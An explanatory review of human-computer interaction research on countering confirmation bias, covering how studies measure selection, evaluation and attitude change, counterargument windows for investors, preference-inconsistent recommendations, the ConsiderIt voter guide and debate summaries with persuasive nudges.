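# Interface designs against confirmation bias: counterargument screens, tag clouds, warning labels and cognitive forcing functions

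## What confirmation bias is and how an interface study measures it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour and recall information that agrees with what one already believes. Francis Bacon described something like it in 1620. The topic became prominent in social psychology after 1957, when Leon Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger argued that people who have committed to a view gather information that supports it and neglect the rest, because they find it unpleasant to read things that conflict with what they think.

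People have long had this bias, and they now bring it to search engines and news feeds. Someone who wonders whether pupils should wear uniforms types a query and picks from a page of results, and no editor is responsible for showing them the other side. Since about 2010, researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use software) have built features meant to counter the bias when people choose what to read. Some show a counterargument or a map of opinions, others label or hide results that agree with the reader, and others make the reader pause. All of these features arrange, mark or delay material that people have already written. Systems in which a language model writes the counterargument are a separate subject.

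Researchers use the terms for confirmation bias inconsistently. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, use "congeniality bias" for the choice of what to read and "confirmation bias" for the whole process, from choosing to remembering. Many interface studies use the term "confirmation bias" when they have only counted clicks. *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* lists half a dozen other names, including "myside bias" and "biased assimilation". Two terms are enough for most purposes. Selection bias is confirmation bias in what a person chooses to open (statisticians use the same phrase for an unrelated problem, an unrepresentative sample). Evaluation bias means rating agreeable information above equally good disagreeable information. Attitude change, the difference between a person's stated position before and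 after, is a third outcome, and often the one that designers care about most.

### One reader, three outcomes

Suppose Marta favours school uniforms and marks her position as +2 on a scale from −3 to +3. She searches the question and opens four results, three of them in favour. On a version of the page with a feature that encourages balance, she opens two on each side, so the feature has improved her selection. But she combs the two articles against uniforms for mistakes and rates their reliability 2 out of 5, while she gives the two in favour a 4, though they are no better argued. Afterwards she still marks +2. A researcher would report a success based on her clicks alone, but no effect based on her opinion alone.

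Conversely, Marta might open only articles in favour of uniforms, find them weaker than she expected, and move to +1. Or she might weigh both sides fairly and stay at +2 because she finds the case for uniforms stronger, which would not be a failure of judgment.

People can select information without bias and still evaluate it in favour of the option they prefer. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) reports three studies of consumer choices in which participants picked product information to read. Before deciding, they showed no tendency to pick information that favoured the product they were leaning towards. Yet they evaluated the information they had picked in that product's favour, both before and after the decision. The result may not apply to politics, because shoppers who are still deciding are not partisans.

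### Counting clicks

The usual selection measure is a simple fraction:

selection score = attitude-confirming clicks ÷ all clicks

Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, used it in two experiments with people who held firm opinions on milk, homework, vegetarianism or school uniforms. Each participant saw a page of 12 results, six supporting and six opposing, with positions that ran from mild to strong. On such a page Marta's first visit, with three confirming clicks out of four, scores 0.75. A reader with no preference scores 0.5 on average, because half of the page agrees with her. (If eight of the 12 results agreed with her, the neutral score would be 0.67, so the number means little without the make-up of the page.)

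People clicked on few results, an average of 3.26 per person in the first experiment and 2.8 in the second. With three clicks, the only possible scores are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so switching one click to the other side moves the score by a third. A person who picked three of the 12 results at random would still score 0 or 1 about 18 percent of the time. One reader's score is therefore almost useless, so researchers compare the averages of groups, here of 53 to 102 people.

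On a page with no intervention, those averages were 0.58 and 0.53, which leaves little bias to remove. The second figure is within one standard error of 0.5, so chance alone could easily produce it. A design that pushes the average far below 0.5 has gone past balance and made people avoid their own side.

A study's measure of confirmation bias also depends on which actions it counts as selection. Buder et al. (2023), in *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, ran three experiments with 320 students in Germany, using a discussion forum where people could reply to earlier comments. Participants were more likely to reply to a comment the more it clashed with their own attitude. Someone can open posts they agree with and reply to posts they disagree with, so a study that logs only one of these actions will miss the other pattern.

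### Ratings and changes of mind

For evaluation the usual measure is a subtraction:

evaluation gap = average rating of agreeable items − average rating of equally good disagreeable items

Marta's gap is 4 − 2 = 2 points. It is hard to ensure that the articles being compared are equally good. If the agreeable articles are better, a positive gap reflects sound judgment rather than bias. A common remedy is to have people from both camps rate the same items. When supporters of uniforms prefer the article in favour and opponents prefer the one against, the quality of the articles cannot explain both preferences. Some researchers skip the subtraction and instead estimate how steeply ratings rise as an item comes closer to the reader's own view.

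Measuring attitude change takes only one question, asked before and after, but the results can mislead. Rieger and colleagues recorded a weakening of the original view as a negative number. They admitted only people who started at 2 or 3 on either side of the scale, so a participant could strengthen by at most one point but weaken by as many as six. People who give an extreme answer once also tend to give a milder one the second time, regardless of what they saw in between. An average drop is therefore weak evidence that an interface worked unless a comparison group with an ordinary page dropped less.

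In the second experiment, 104 people opened no results, so they had no selection score, and the main analysis excluded them. Their attitudes still weakened by 1.01 points on average, compared with 0.84 among people who opened results. Perhaps seeing the results page was enough to weaken their attitudes, or perhaps much of the shift has nothing to do with reading.

Comparing attitudes only before and after a session also misses any changes in between. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, asked 1,321 people for their attitude four times, once at the start and once after each of three searches. They separated accumulative change, which adds up the size of every move, from directional change, which compares only the last answer with the first. Someone who goes from +2 to +1, back to +2 and down to +1 again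 has an accumulative change of three points but a directional change of only one. Most of the change came with the first search, so experiments with only one search page may not miss much.

### How to read an effect size

Studies measure clicks, ratings and attitudes in different units, so researchers convert their results into effect sizes to compare them. Three effect sizes are common in this literature.

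Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical individual lies from the average. If agreeable articles average 3.8, disagreeable ones average 3.4, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.5.

Cohen's f, like Cohen's d, measures the size of an effect, but it is used for experiments with more than two groups. It divides the spread of the group averages by the spread of individuals within the groups. With two groups of equal size, f is half of d.

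Partial eta squared is the proportion of the variation between people that one feature of an experiment accounts for, after setting aside what the other features explain. It equals f² ÷ (1 + f²). Rieger and colleagues found an f of 0.35 for the effect of their first set of page designs on clicking, which gives a partial eta squared of about 0.11, so the designs accounted for about 11 percent of this variation.

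The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed rough benchmarks that most of the field still uses:

| Measure | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cohen's f | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Partial eta squared | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The benchmarks also help readers interpret null results. Rieger and colleagues chose their sample sizes, 282 and 307 people, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium effect (an f of 0.25). When an experiment of that size finds no effect, a medium effect is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

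### How strong the bias is, and in whom

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) provides the standard estimate of bias in what people choose to read. This meta-analysis statistically pooled 91 earlier studies with just under 8,000 participants in total. In the typical study, participants stated a view or made a decision, then chose what to read from a list of titles, half of which supported that view or decision. The average preference for supporting material was d = 0.36, between small and medium on Cohen's benchmarks.

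That corresponds to odds of 1.92 to 1, so a person who must choose between an agreeable and a disagreeable article takes the agreeable one about 66 percent of the time. Co-author Dolores Albarracín described the result more optimistically to the Illinois News Bureau, saying that people are willing to look at the other side close to one time in three.

The pooled figure of 0.66 is dated. The median publication year of the results was 1981, more than four-fifths of the groups consisted of university students, and the most common list offered two articles on each side. It is not a figure to expect on a modern results page, and the ordinary search pages produced lower ones, 0.58 and 0.53.

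The variation around the average is more useful to a designer than the average itself. On issues tied to people's values, such as abortion, d rose to 0.51, against 0.24 on other issues. It fell to zero when the material supporting participants' views came from poor sources. It reversed to −0.39 when the opposing material was more useful for the task, for instance because the participant was about to debate the question. Only 11 of the 300 groups were in that position, so the exact size is uncertain. Still, the reversal suggests that people will seek out opposing arguments when they have a use for them, which most interfaces don't provide.

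Hart and colleagues measured only bias in which information people select. They cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a smaller bias in memory (d = 0.23). Nobody had yet done a meta-analysis of bias in how people interpret what they read.

The more recent *Assessing Susceptibility Factors of Confirmation Bias in News Feed Reading* (Boonprakong, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) studied choosing, judging and remembering in the same people. In a laboratory, 42 people from a university network in Melbourne saw tweets on abortion, same-sex marriage and vegetarianism, four on each side of each topic. They first ranked the headlines by how much they wanted to read them. They then read the feed, did a few sums as a distraction, and wrote down everything they could remember. Finally, they rated how reliable, clear and sensible each tweet was.

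The bias in both the ranking and the rating was stronger when participants held strong political beliefs or saw the content as taking a strong stance. In this sample, strong political belief meant strong liberal belief, because almost nobody leaned conservative. Ratings showed no clear bias for tweets that seemed mild. Participants with high interest in the topic also gave more biased ratings.

The results for thinking style were less clear. Boonprakong and colleagues measured it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one version, a toothbrush and toothpaste cost $2.50 together, and the toothbrush costs $2.00 more than the toothpaste. Most people first think the toothpaste costs 50 cents, but it costs 25. In the main analysis, low scorers showed more bias in their ratings. But when the researchers split the sample into low and high scorers, the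 two groups were almost the same on the measure of how strongly agreement affected ratings, at 2.96 and 2.83, with standard errors of about half a point. In the memory task, low scorers remembered opposing tweets better than ones they agreed with, the opposite of what the textbook definition of confirmation bias predicts.

Need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, made no difference in any of the three tasks. Rieger and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.21) between it and the puzzle test, though the two are easy to confuse.

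These results call for some caution because the team ran 18 separate regressions on 42 people, and a few positive results would turn up by chance. Most participants also held the same position on abortion and same-sex marriage, so a preference for agreeable tweets is hard to distinguish from a shared opinion that those tweets were better. The findings on strong beliefs and strong content are the most believable, partly because they appeared in two tasks and fit the older result on value-laden issues.

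### Automatic and reflective nudges

Many of the designs researchers have tried against confirmation bias are nudges, which change how a page presents choices to steer behaviour without removing any option. An automatic nudge works through effort or defaults, for example by covering a search result until the user clicks a button to see it. A reflective nudge prompts thought, for example with a label warning that a result may reinforce an existing opinion.

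Both kinds of nudge have critics. An automatic nudge can steer people without their noticing its purpose, and critics usually complain that it is paternalistic and teaches them nothing. A reflective nudge leaves the decision with the reader but requires attention, and people fall back on agreeable results partly because searching has already used up their attention. Designers often combine the two, for example by printing the warning on the cover. If clicks then fall, readers may have taken the warning to heart or simply avoided the extra click, and the selection score is the same either way. A prompt to think could in principle give people a reason to judge an article more fairly and to reconsider a belief, provided they read it, whereas an extra click gives them no reason to do either.

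## Counterarguments shown on a separate screen

The idea behind the counterargument screen is older than the web. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) told some people to be fair when judging evidence and others to imagine that the same evidence had pointed the other way. The second instruction reduced bias more, and information-systems researchers later tried to get a similar effect from software.

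### Asking for fairness and asking for the opposite

The 1984 paper reused an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper had published in 1979. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about two supposed studies of whether executions deter murder, one that seemed to confirm their view and one that seemed to contradict it. Both groups found the study supporting their view more convincing, in its methods as well as its results. After reading about both studies, they held more extreme views than before.

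In *How to overcome bias*, the psychologist Stafford (2017) explains that the follow-up tested two explanations for bias. If people are biased because they believe what they want to believe, a stronger wish to be fair should correct the bias, but if they fail to ask the right questions, they need a method. One group read an instruction to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror. The other group received no goal, only an instruction to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study as highly, or as poorly, if it had produced the opposite result.

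An opponent of the death penalty might read that murder rates fell in states that used it, and object that those states differ from the others in many ways. The procedure makes her ask whether she would have raised that objection if murder rates had risen. If not, she should either drop it or apply it to the studies she likes as well.

People who had tried to be fair showed the same bias as those in the original experiment. According to Stafford, people who had considered the opposite no longer rated the study they agreed with as better (what interface studies call evaluation bias), and their views did not become more extreme.

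Lord and colleagues concluded, more modestly, that considering the opposite had a greater corrective effect than trying to be fair, which leaves room for some remaining bias. Their two experiments had 150 participants in total, and each compared at least two kinds of instruction, so the groups averaged fewer than 40 people. With groups that small, it is possible to detect a large difference between instructions, but not to tell a reader with no bias from one with a little.

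The other experiment dealt with impressions of personality. Someone who wants to find out whether a stranger is outgoing will often ask about parties and seldom about quiet evenings, and the answers tend to confirm the guess. This is closer to selection bias, because the error lies in which information the person seeks. Again, considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair. Across the two experiments, Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. In the 1984 work, these materials are the closest thing to an interface feature.

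This design helps rule out the possibility that participants were only trying to please the researchers. Participants often do this, and an instruction to be unbiased makes it very clear what the researchers want. If a wish to please had explained the results, that instruction should have worked at least as well as the other instruction.

### Better judgment, or a retreat to the middle

It is less clear why considering the opposite works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, describes two ways it could make people's answers look less biased without making them weigh the evidence more carefully. People who face two opposing possibilities may simply choose an answer between them. Or the exercise may make them feel unsure, so that they pick the middle of the scale to express their doubt.

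A task with a correct answer can help separate these explanations from real improvement. In Wason's rule-discovery task, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. They propose other triples, hear whether each one fits, and then say what they think the rule is. Most suspect something like "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12, which fits, but they learn little from it. The rule is "increasing numbers", and to discover that they have to try triples that break their own guess. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* reports that people trained to use opposites solved the task significantly more often. Averaging can't explain that result, because the task has no middle answer to choose. Averaging may still play a part when people rate studies of the death penalty, where a middle answer is always available.

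The alternative may not have to be the exact opposite either. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that considering any plausible alternative outcome leads people to imagine several others. They tested this in three experiments in which participants explained hypothetical outcomes. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that considering any alternative had similar benefits. The review adds that there is little evidence on whether the strategy improves doctors' reasoning, so its success in laboratory tasks may not carry over to work under pressure.

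This flexibility is useful for designers. An investor deciding between two companies could benefit from considering the possibility that both will do badly, which a strict for-and-against format leaves out.

### How the second window works

An instruction to consider the opposite has an obvious practical weakness, which is that readers have to remember it each time they read something. Software can supply the reminder at the right moment. Hsu, Huang and Linden (2011), in *Computer-mediated Counter-Arguments and Individual Learning*, published such a system in the journal *Educational Technology & Society*. It works as follows:

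1. The investor makes a quick first choice between two companies.
2. The investor clicks on a news headline, and the story opens in its own window.
3. The window stays open until the investor closes it by hand.
4. Closing it opens a second window, with a message that points the other way.

The quick choice gives the investor a preference to defend before the reading begins. Closing the window by hand makes the second message more likely to arrive after the story, instead of competing with it for attention. If the story reported a large new order, for example, the second message might be that the company is struggling to fill its existing orders.

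The second message opens automatically, and the investor can't prevent this but can easily close it unread. The system changes what the investor sees after clicking a headline but doesn't interfere with the choice of headlines. An investor who clicks only on good news about a favourite company will get the same selection score as on an ordinary page.

The second window follows the 1984 procedure only loosely. Lord and colleagues had readers imagine that a study had found the opposite result and then check whether they would have judged it by the same standards. The window shows an opposing message without requiring this check. Balanced reading alone was not enough for the 1979 participants, who each read one death-penalty study on each side but still rated the studies with bias and held more extreme views afterward.

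Still, supplied arguments can help under some conditions. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compares three treatments for people who have read about a research study and then learned that it was invented. One is awareness training, and the other two use counterarguments. In counter-explanation, people write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis themselves, with an example to start them off. In counter-speech, they receive three such arguments, and the researchers ask them to spend time on these and think of more. The paper's subtitle indicates that counter-speech was among the effective treatments. But counter-speech also included a prompt to think and a statement that the opposite might be true. A bare message in a second window has neither, so the result only partly supports using one.

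The kind of counterargument may matter too. In *How to Better Reduce Confirmation Bias?*, Huang, Parolia and Shih (2010) examined two types of counterargument in different stock-investment settings. They argued that different decisions call for different types, so no single template for the second message would suit every investor.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished reasons that rebut a conclusion from reasons that undercut the support for it. This distinction, which is independent of their paper, makes the thesis plausible. "The company's main customer is leaving" rebuts an optimistic story about the company's prospects. "The story relies on the company's own forecast" undercuts the story without implying that the prospects are bad. A message that supports the opposite conclusion is a rebuttal, whereas the 1984 procedure mostly undercuts, because it has readers consider whether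 the method deserves their trust.

### Ten of each

The second window shows an opposing message for each item an investor opens, so the investor sees equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable items. For example, an investor who favours a company might open eight favourable items and two unfavourable ones. The second window then adds eight unfavourable messages and two favourable ones, for a total of ten of each.

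The same happens with any other mix, so someone who opens *a* favourable and *b* unfavourable items ends with *a* + *b* of each. In *Differential Bias*, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) measure the imbalance of a text as the absolute difference between its number of arguments for and against. By that measure, the imbalance of the investor's reading drops from 6 to 0, but the amount of reading doubles.

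There is a case for doing this automatically. Palomino and colleagues showed 571 crowd workers pairs of short texts, each made of four arguments, and asked which text was more biased. The workers noticed extreme imbalance but missed subtler differences unless they had some training. Comparing two texts side by side is also easier than keeping track of the balance in one's own reading. An investor who has read six favorable stories and four unfavorable ones may well feel that the reading was even.

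The drawback is that the rule gives ten of each regardless of the overall balance of evidence. An investor who opens ten random stories about a company whose news is four-fifths favourable might get eight good and two bad. Another investor, following a company whose news is evenly split, might get the same mix by picking the pleasant headlines. The second window leaves both with ten good and ten bad, which corrects the second investor's selection but makes the first investor's picture less accurate.

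The rule also doesn't depend on what the reader believes. When the investor who favours a company chooses to open bad news about it, the system shows good news, so two of the ten extra messages in the example support the investor's existing view. A system that used the investor's first choice could leave out those two, but it would then be countering the reader's opinion and not just the last message read.

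### When balanced reading strengthens the first choice

People can weigh what they read unevenly, so exposure to opposing views solves only part of the problem. In a 2012 paper on counterarguments supplied by computer, Huang, Hsu and Ku linked strong preconceptions to selective reading (selection bias), skewed adjustment and confidence. Adjustment is skewed when people shift their views more after reading an agreeable item than after an equally strong disagreeable one, so their confidence can grow even while they read both sides.

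A toy calculation shows how the skew interacts with the second window. Let each favourable item raise the investor's confidence in the company by two points and each unfavourable item lower it by one. Ten opened items then have these effects:

| Opened (favourable / unfavourable) | Selection score | Change in confidence without the second window | Change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 1.0 | +20 | +10 |
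| 8 / 2 | 0.8 | +14 | +10 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.6 | +8 | +10 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.5 | +5 | +10 |

For the investor who opens eight favourable items and two unfavourable ones, the window reduces the gain in confidence from 14 points to 10. Some gain remains because ten favourable items add 20 points and ten unfavourable ones subtract only 10. For the investor who opens six and four, the window increases the gain from 8 points to 10. This investor's selection was already fairly even, and the window doubles the number of items to which the skewed adjustment applies.

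In general, if a favourable item raises confidence by *p* and an unfavourable one lowers it by *q*, the change without the window is *ap* − *bq*. With the window it is (*a* + *b*)(*p* − *q*). The window lowers final confidence only when *a*/*b* is larger than *p*/*q*, that is, when the person leans towards the favourable side more strongly in selecting items than in adjusting their confidence.

That condition is harder to meet than it seems. The average selection scores on Rieger and colleagues' ordinary search pages correspond to ratios of only about 1.4 to 1 and 1.1 to 1. With selection that mild, a fairly modest skew in adjustment would be enough to make a second window backfire. The model is crude, because real readers tire, discount repeated points and don't simply add up their impressions, and a vivid counterargument may count for more than the story it follows. But it does suggest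 that the window would most help people who read almost entirely on one side and judge fairly once they see the other. The 1984 procedure looks better for people who already read both sides but judge them unfairly, because it acts on how they judge.

### What the experiment with MBA students can support

Hsu and colleagues tried the system on 187 part-time MBA students, 92 with the second window and 95 without it. They compared how far each group had rethought its assumptions, how far it had kept them, and how satisfied it was with the decision process and its outcome. They presented the second window as an aid to learning.

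It makes sense to measure rethinking and keeping assumptions on separate scales, even though they sound like opposites. An investor can drop the belief that a company is well managed and become surer that its market is growing. High scores on both scales would then be accurate.

Groups of 92 and 95 are respectable for this field. They give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.41, a little below Cohen's benchmark for a medium effect, but a small difference would often go undetected. With groups of this size, a difference has to reach roughly d = 0.29 to be statistically significant, so if the true effect of the window were 0.2, any significant result would overstate it.

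A bigger problem is that the learning was self-reported. Someone who has just closed a series of windows with opposing messages has an easy reason to say yes when asked whether they rethought their assumptions. That answer may be sincere, but it may reflect what the windows showed more than how seriously the person considered it. Marta, the supporter of school uniforms, could honestly report that she had reconsidered her position and still mark +2.

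The purpose of the window was also obvious to the people using it. Hsu and colleagues compared a version with the window to a version without it. Participants who saw the window could guess that the researchers hoped for open-mindedness and report it in the questionnaire, while the comparison group had no such cue. The 1984 study by Lord and colleagues is less open to this objection because it included a group explicitly told to be unbiased. That group did no better than people without the instruction, so a mere wish to please is an unlikely explanation for the study's result.

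The same two-group design also leaves it unclear which feature of the second window led people to rethink. The window showed them an opposing message, but it also gave them more to read and interrupted them more. An interruption alone may lead people to think again, which is the idea behind cognitive forcing functions (designs that require some thought or action before the user can go on). A third group, whose second window contained neutral background on the company, would have helped separate these explanations. If that group had reported as much rethinking as the group that saw the counterargument, the opposing message would not have been needed to produce the effect.

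Satisfaction helps designers judge whether people will put up with a window that opens by itself after every story. This matters because outside a laboratory, users can switch the window off or learn to close it unread. But a rise or fall in satisfaction doesn't show whether bias went down, because a person can be very satisfied with a one-sided search, and a good counterargument may leave an investor less comfortable with a sound choice.

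Finally, the students chose between two companies, and neither choice was scored as better, so the experiment can't show that the second window improved anyone's decision, even if every self-report was accurate. Later papers sometimes overstate what this line of research found. Palomino and colleagues, for instance, cite the 2012 paper by Huang, Hsu and Ku as showing that counterarguments improve decision outcomes, which is more than that paper's abstract reports.

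Wason's task suggests one way to test the stronger claim. Researchers could give investors a disguised company's accounts from some years ago and ask them to judge something that is now known, such as whether the company later defaulted on its debts. They would need many companies, because even a careful reader could misjudge a single one through bad luck. They would also need cases where the evidence at the time leaned heavily to one side, because showing ten messages of each kind would be most likely to mislead investors there.

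## Recommending opposing views, and debate pages with both sides

A recommendation is gentler than the second window in the previous section, which the investor could not stop from opening. It only marks an item in a list, and the reader can open that item, pick another or never notice the mark. It also appears earlier, while the reader is still choosing, so unlike the second window, it can act directly on selection bias.

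### Recommending what the reader disagrees with

Most recommender systems suggest things that resemble what a user already likes, which for opinions means views the user already holds. *Preference-inconsistent recommendations* (Schwind, Cress and colleagues, 2012) studied the opposite approach. Participants stated which side of a debated topic they preferred and then saw arguments from both sides, one of them marked as recommended. The recommendation was "preference-inconsistent" when the marked argument opposed the participant's stated preference. Participants then chose arguments to read and rated them.

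Accepting one recommendation can improve a reader's selection score a lot. Marta, the supporter of school uniforms, opened three articles in favour and one against, a score of 0.75. If she swaps one of the favourable articles for a recommended one against uniforms, her score drops to 0.5 and the bias seems to be gone. But she may have opened it out of curiosity, or because she assumed that the system recommends good articles. A stricter measure would leave out the recommended article. Marta's other three choices score 0.67, so most of the improvement came from the recommended one.

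In a later chapter, *The Case for Preference-Inconsistent Recommendations* (2014), Christina Schwind and Jürgen Buder argue that critical thinking requires knowing the range of views on a question. They conclude from their experiments that opposing recommendations improve how people select and evaluate what they read, and how thoroughly they think about it. Their earlier results support a more qualified conclusion about evaluation.

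*Reducing confirmation bias and evaluation bias* (Schwind and Buder, 2012) reports two studies of when recommending opposing views works. The recommendations reduced selection bias in every condition. However, they reduced evaluation bias only among people with no prior knowledge of the topic in the first study, and only when participants were cooperating rather than competing in the second.

Knowledgeable and competitive readers opened more of the opposing arguments but still judged them by a harsher standard. Their knowledge likely helped them find objections, and competing gave them a motive to use them. This fits the finding by Hart and colleagues that people seek out opposing material when they are about to debate a question, since someone preparing for a debate has good reason to read the other side's case but no reason to judge it generously.

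The split matters because websites usually record clicks, not judgments. A class of students working together on an unfamiliar topic and a forum of experienced political opponents could produce the same encouraging click data, but probably only the students would judge the opposing arguments more fairly. Most designers would want the method to work on the forum.

Readers may also follow such recommendations without enjoying them. A 2011 paper by Schwind and her co-authors on users' reactions is titled *I will do it, but I don't like it*. This dislike hardly matters in an experiment, but users of a real site can leave if they don't like the recommendations.

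### Readers who seek diversity and readers who avoid challenge

Munson and Resnick (2010) varied how many items in a collection of political opinion pieces supported or challenged a reader's views, and examined how satisfied readers were with the collection. They also tested whether highlighting the agreeable items or putting them first made a collection with fewer of them more pleasant.

Some readers were diversity-seeking and others were challenge-averse. Averaging over both groups can mislead, because a page split evenly between two sides may bore one group and annoy the other even if it suits the average reader.

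Neither highlighting nor sorting helped challenge-averse readers. Highlighting seemed to make their satisfaction with mostly agreeable collections more extreme, without raising it overall. Sorting the agreeable items to the top appeared to lower their satisfaction, perhaps because the list then ended with all the items they disliked.

Given this result, a recommender that learns each user's taste would show opposing views to the diversity-seekers, who need the least encouragement. But showing these views to everyone risks losing the challenge-averse users.

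### A pro and con list built from other people's points

A debate page can avoid part of this difficulty by giving readers a use for the opposing side. In *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt* (2012), Kriplean, Morgan and colleagues describe a website based on Benjamin Franklin's habit of dividing a sheet of paper into two columns, one for reasons in favour and one for reasons against. ConsiderIt lets users fill the columns with points that strangers have written:

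1. The user reads a neutral description of a proposal and sets a slider between strong support and strong opposition.
2. Below it is an empty list with two columns. The margins show four pros and four cons from other users.
3. Clicking an arrow copies a point into the user's list, and a new point takes its place in the margin. Users can also write points of their own, which others can then adopt.
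4. A second slider asks whether the user's position has changed.
5. After submitting, the user sees a bar chart of seven groups, from strong supporters to strong opponents. Clicking on a bar brings up the pros and cons that matter most to that group.

The margins work like recommendations, with equal numbers for each side whatever the user thinks. An empty column is also easy to see, and Kriplean and colleagues suspected that it prompts people to look for something to fill it.

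To decide which points to show first, the site combines three scores. One is the share of people who adopted a point after seeing it, and another is the number who adopted it. The third, "diverse appeal", rewards points that people adopt at similar rates across the seven groups:

diverse appeal = −Σ *p* log₇ *p*

Here *p* is one group's adoption rate divided by the total of all seven groups' rates, and the formula sums over the groups. Scores range from 0, when only one group adopts a point, to 1, when every group adopts it at the same rate. If the three supporting groups adopt a point equally often and no other group adopts it, it scores 0.56.

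Because the formula uses rates, a large group can't outvote a small one. If 20 of 100 strong supporters and 2 of 10 strong opponents adopt a point, both groups count the same. The drawback is that one more click among the ten opponents would raise their rate by half. The formula also gives the highest score to a point that all groups find equally unconvincing, so the site needs the other two scores too. The site weights all three equally, which its designers admit was arbitrary.

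### ConsiderIt in a real election

The team opened the site to the public as the Living Voters Guide before the November 2010 election in Washington State. It covered nine ballot measures, including a contested income tax on high earners. In about six weeks it drew 8,813 visitors, of whom 468 registered and submitted a position on at least one measure.

Users put at least one point into 678 lists and left another 503 empty. Of the 678 lists, 41.4 percent contained both a pro and a con. The figure was 53 percent among lists with two or more points, the only ones that could contain both, and about 24 percent among all submitted positions, including those with empty lists.

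Kriplean and colleagues found these numbers encouraging for a partisan election, and they are encouraging for a voluntary tool. But they are still far from what readers with no preference would produce. Lists with two or more points averaged nearly five, and five points drawn at random from equal numbers of pros and cons would include both sides about 94 percent of the time. Most of that gap may not be bias, since people were listing the reasons they found important, and a person with a firm view should have more of them on one side. Still, the two-column layout did not remove a strong lean toward one side. The lean was greatest among people with strong positions, who were the least likely to list both pros and cons.

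Of the 599 relevant lists, 33.7 percent included a point written by someone who took the opposite position on the measure. The point itself didn't have to be an opposing argument. For example, a list would count if a supporter of the income tax adopted a pro that an opponent had written as a concession, even if the list contained no cons.

The site didn't show where an author stood, and the team thought this might have made people more willing to adopt opponents' points. It also had a drawback, because users' biggest difficulty was deciding which claims to trust, and those in a small laboratory study wanted to know more about the authors. Such information could help users decide what to trust, but if it included authors' politics, it might also give readers a reason to dismiss half of the points.

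One of the seven people in that laboratory study began to reconsider his position while using the bar chart. He was looking through the points that strong opponents of a measure had adopted when he noticed a pro that he had found convincing himself. He took it more seriously because even the other side conceded it. The team forgot to log clicks on the bars in the public version, so nobody knows how many voters used the chart this way.

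The evidence on attitudes comes from three sources, which disagree. The site recorded slider movements for part of the election period. In 38.3 percent of those positions, the user moved a slider both before and after building a list, and in nearly half of these cases the position shifted by at least one group. The site also recorded 25 users who came back on another day and updated a position. In a survey after the election, 46.3 percent of about 54 respondents said that they had changed their position on at least one measure. The directions were very different:

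| Direction of change | Slider records | Updates on another day | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became stronger | 56.7% | 36.7% | 12% |
| Became milder | 30.0% | 9.0% | 32% |
| Switched sides | 13.3% | 54.5% | 56% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the slider records count positions, while the survey counts people and drew a small, unusually liberal group. The slider updates also come from few people, and those who go back to edit a position are probably more likely than others to have changed their minds. Even so, the contrast is a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Based on the survey alone, the guide would seem to have opened many minds, but most of the positions that moved in the slider records went further in the direction the user was already leaning. People who become surer of what they already thought may not regard this as changing their position, so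 a survey could miss it.

Becoming surer after weighing both sides can be reasonable, but it can also result from the skewed adjustment that could make a second window backfire. The deployment doesn't show which of these happened. Kriplean and colleagues also say that without a comparison group they can't tell whether the two columns caused any of the balance they observed. A version of the site with a single mixed list would have been a good comparison.

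The survey also fits what Munson and Resnick found. On average, respondents who already leaned one way rated opposing points somewhat more helpful (3.30) than undecided respondents rated points in general (2.83). Opinions of the opposing points varied much more than opinions of the supporting ones, as expected if some readers seek challenge and others avoid it.

### Debate summaries with a personal nudge

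Building a list takes effort, and long debates are already tiring to read. In *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the work with a summary. They reasoned that overloaded readers fall back on material they agree with, so a page that is easier to take in should help them consider the other side.

The 212 participants had strong views on school uniforms, capital punishment or choosing a baby's sex. They imagined that they had paused a discussion with a colleague to look for more arguments. They then visited a debate page with 18 short contributions, which made three arguments for each side. One group saw only the contributions. The other three groups also saw a summary that listed two arguments per side, with a button to reveal a third.

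A sentence above the summary encouraged people to read it, and its wording differed between the three groups. One group saw a neutral sentence. For another, the researchers used a 26-item questionnaire to identify which of six persuasion strategies each person was most susceptible to, and chose a sentence to match. For instance, a person who tends to follow the majority might read that many others had used the summary. The third group saw a persuasive sentence picked at random.

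The study tested memory, which few interface studies measure. Participants saw ten arguments, six from the debate and four new ones, and said whether anyone had made each one in the debate. The main score was the share of correct answers on the five arguments that opposed the participant's view.

Neither the summary nor the tailored sentence detectably changed that score. There was also little bias to correct, since people across all groups answered correctly for 64 percent of opposing arguments and 68 percent of agreeable ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

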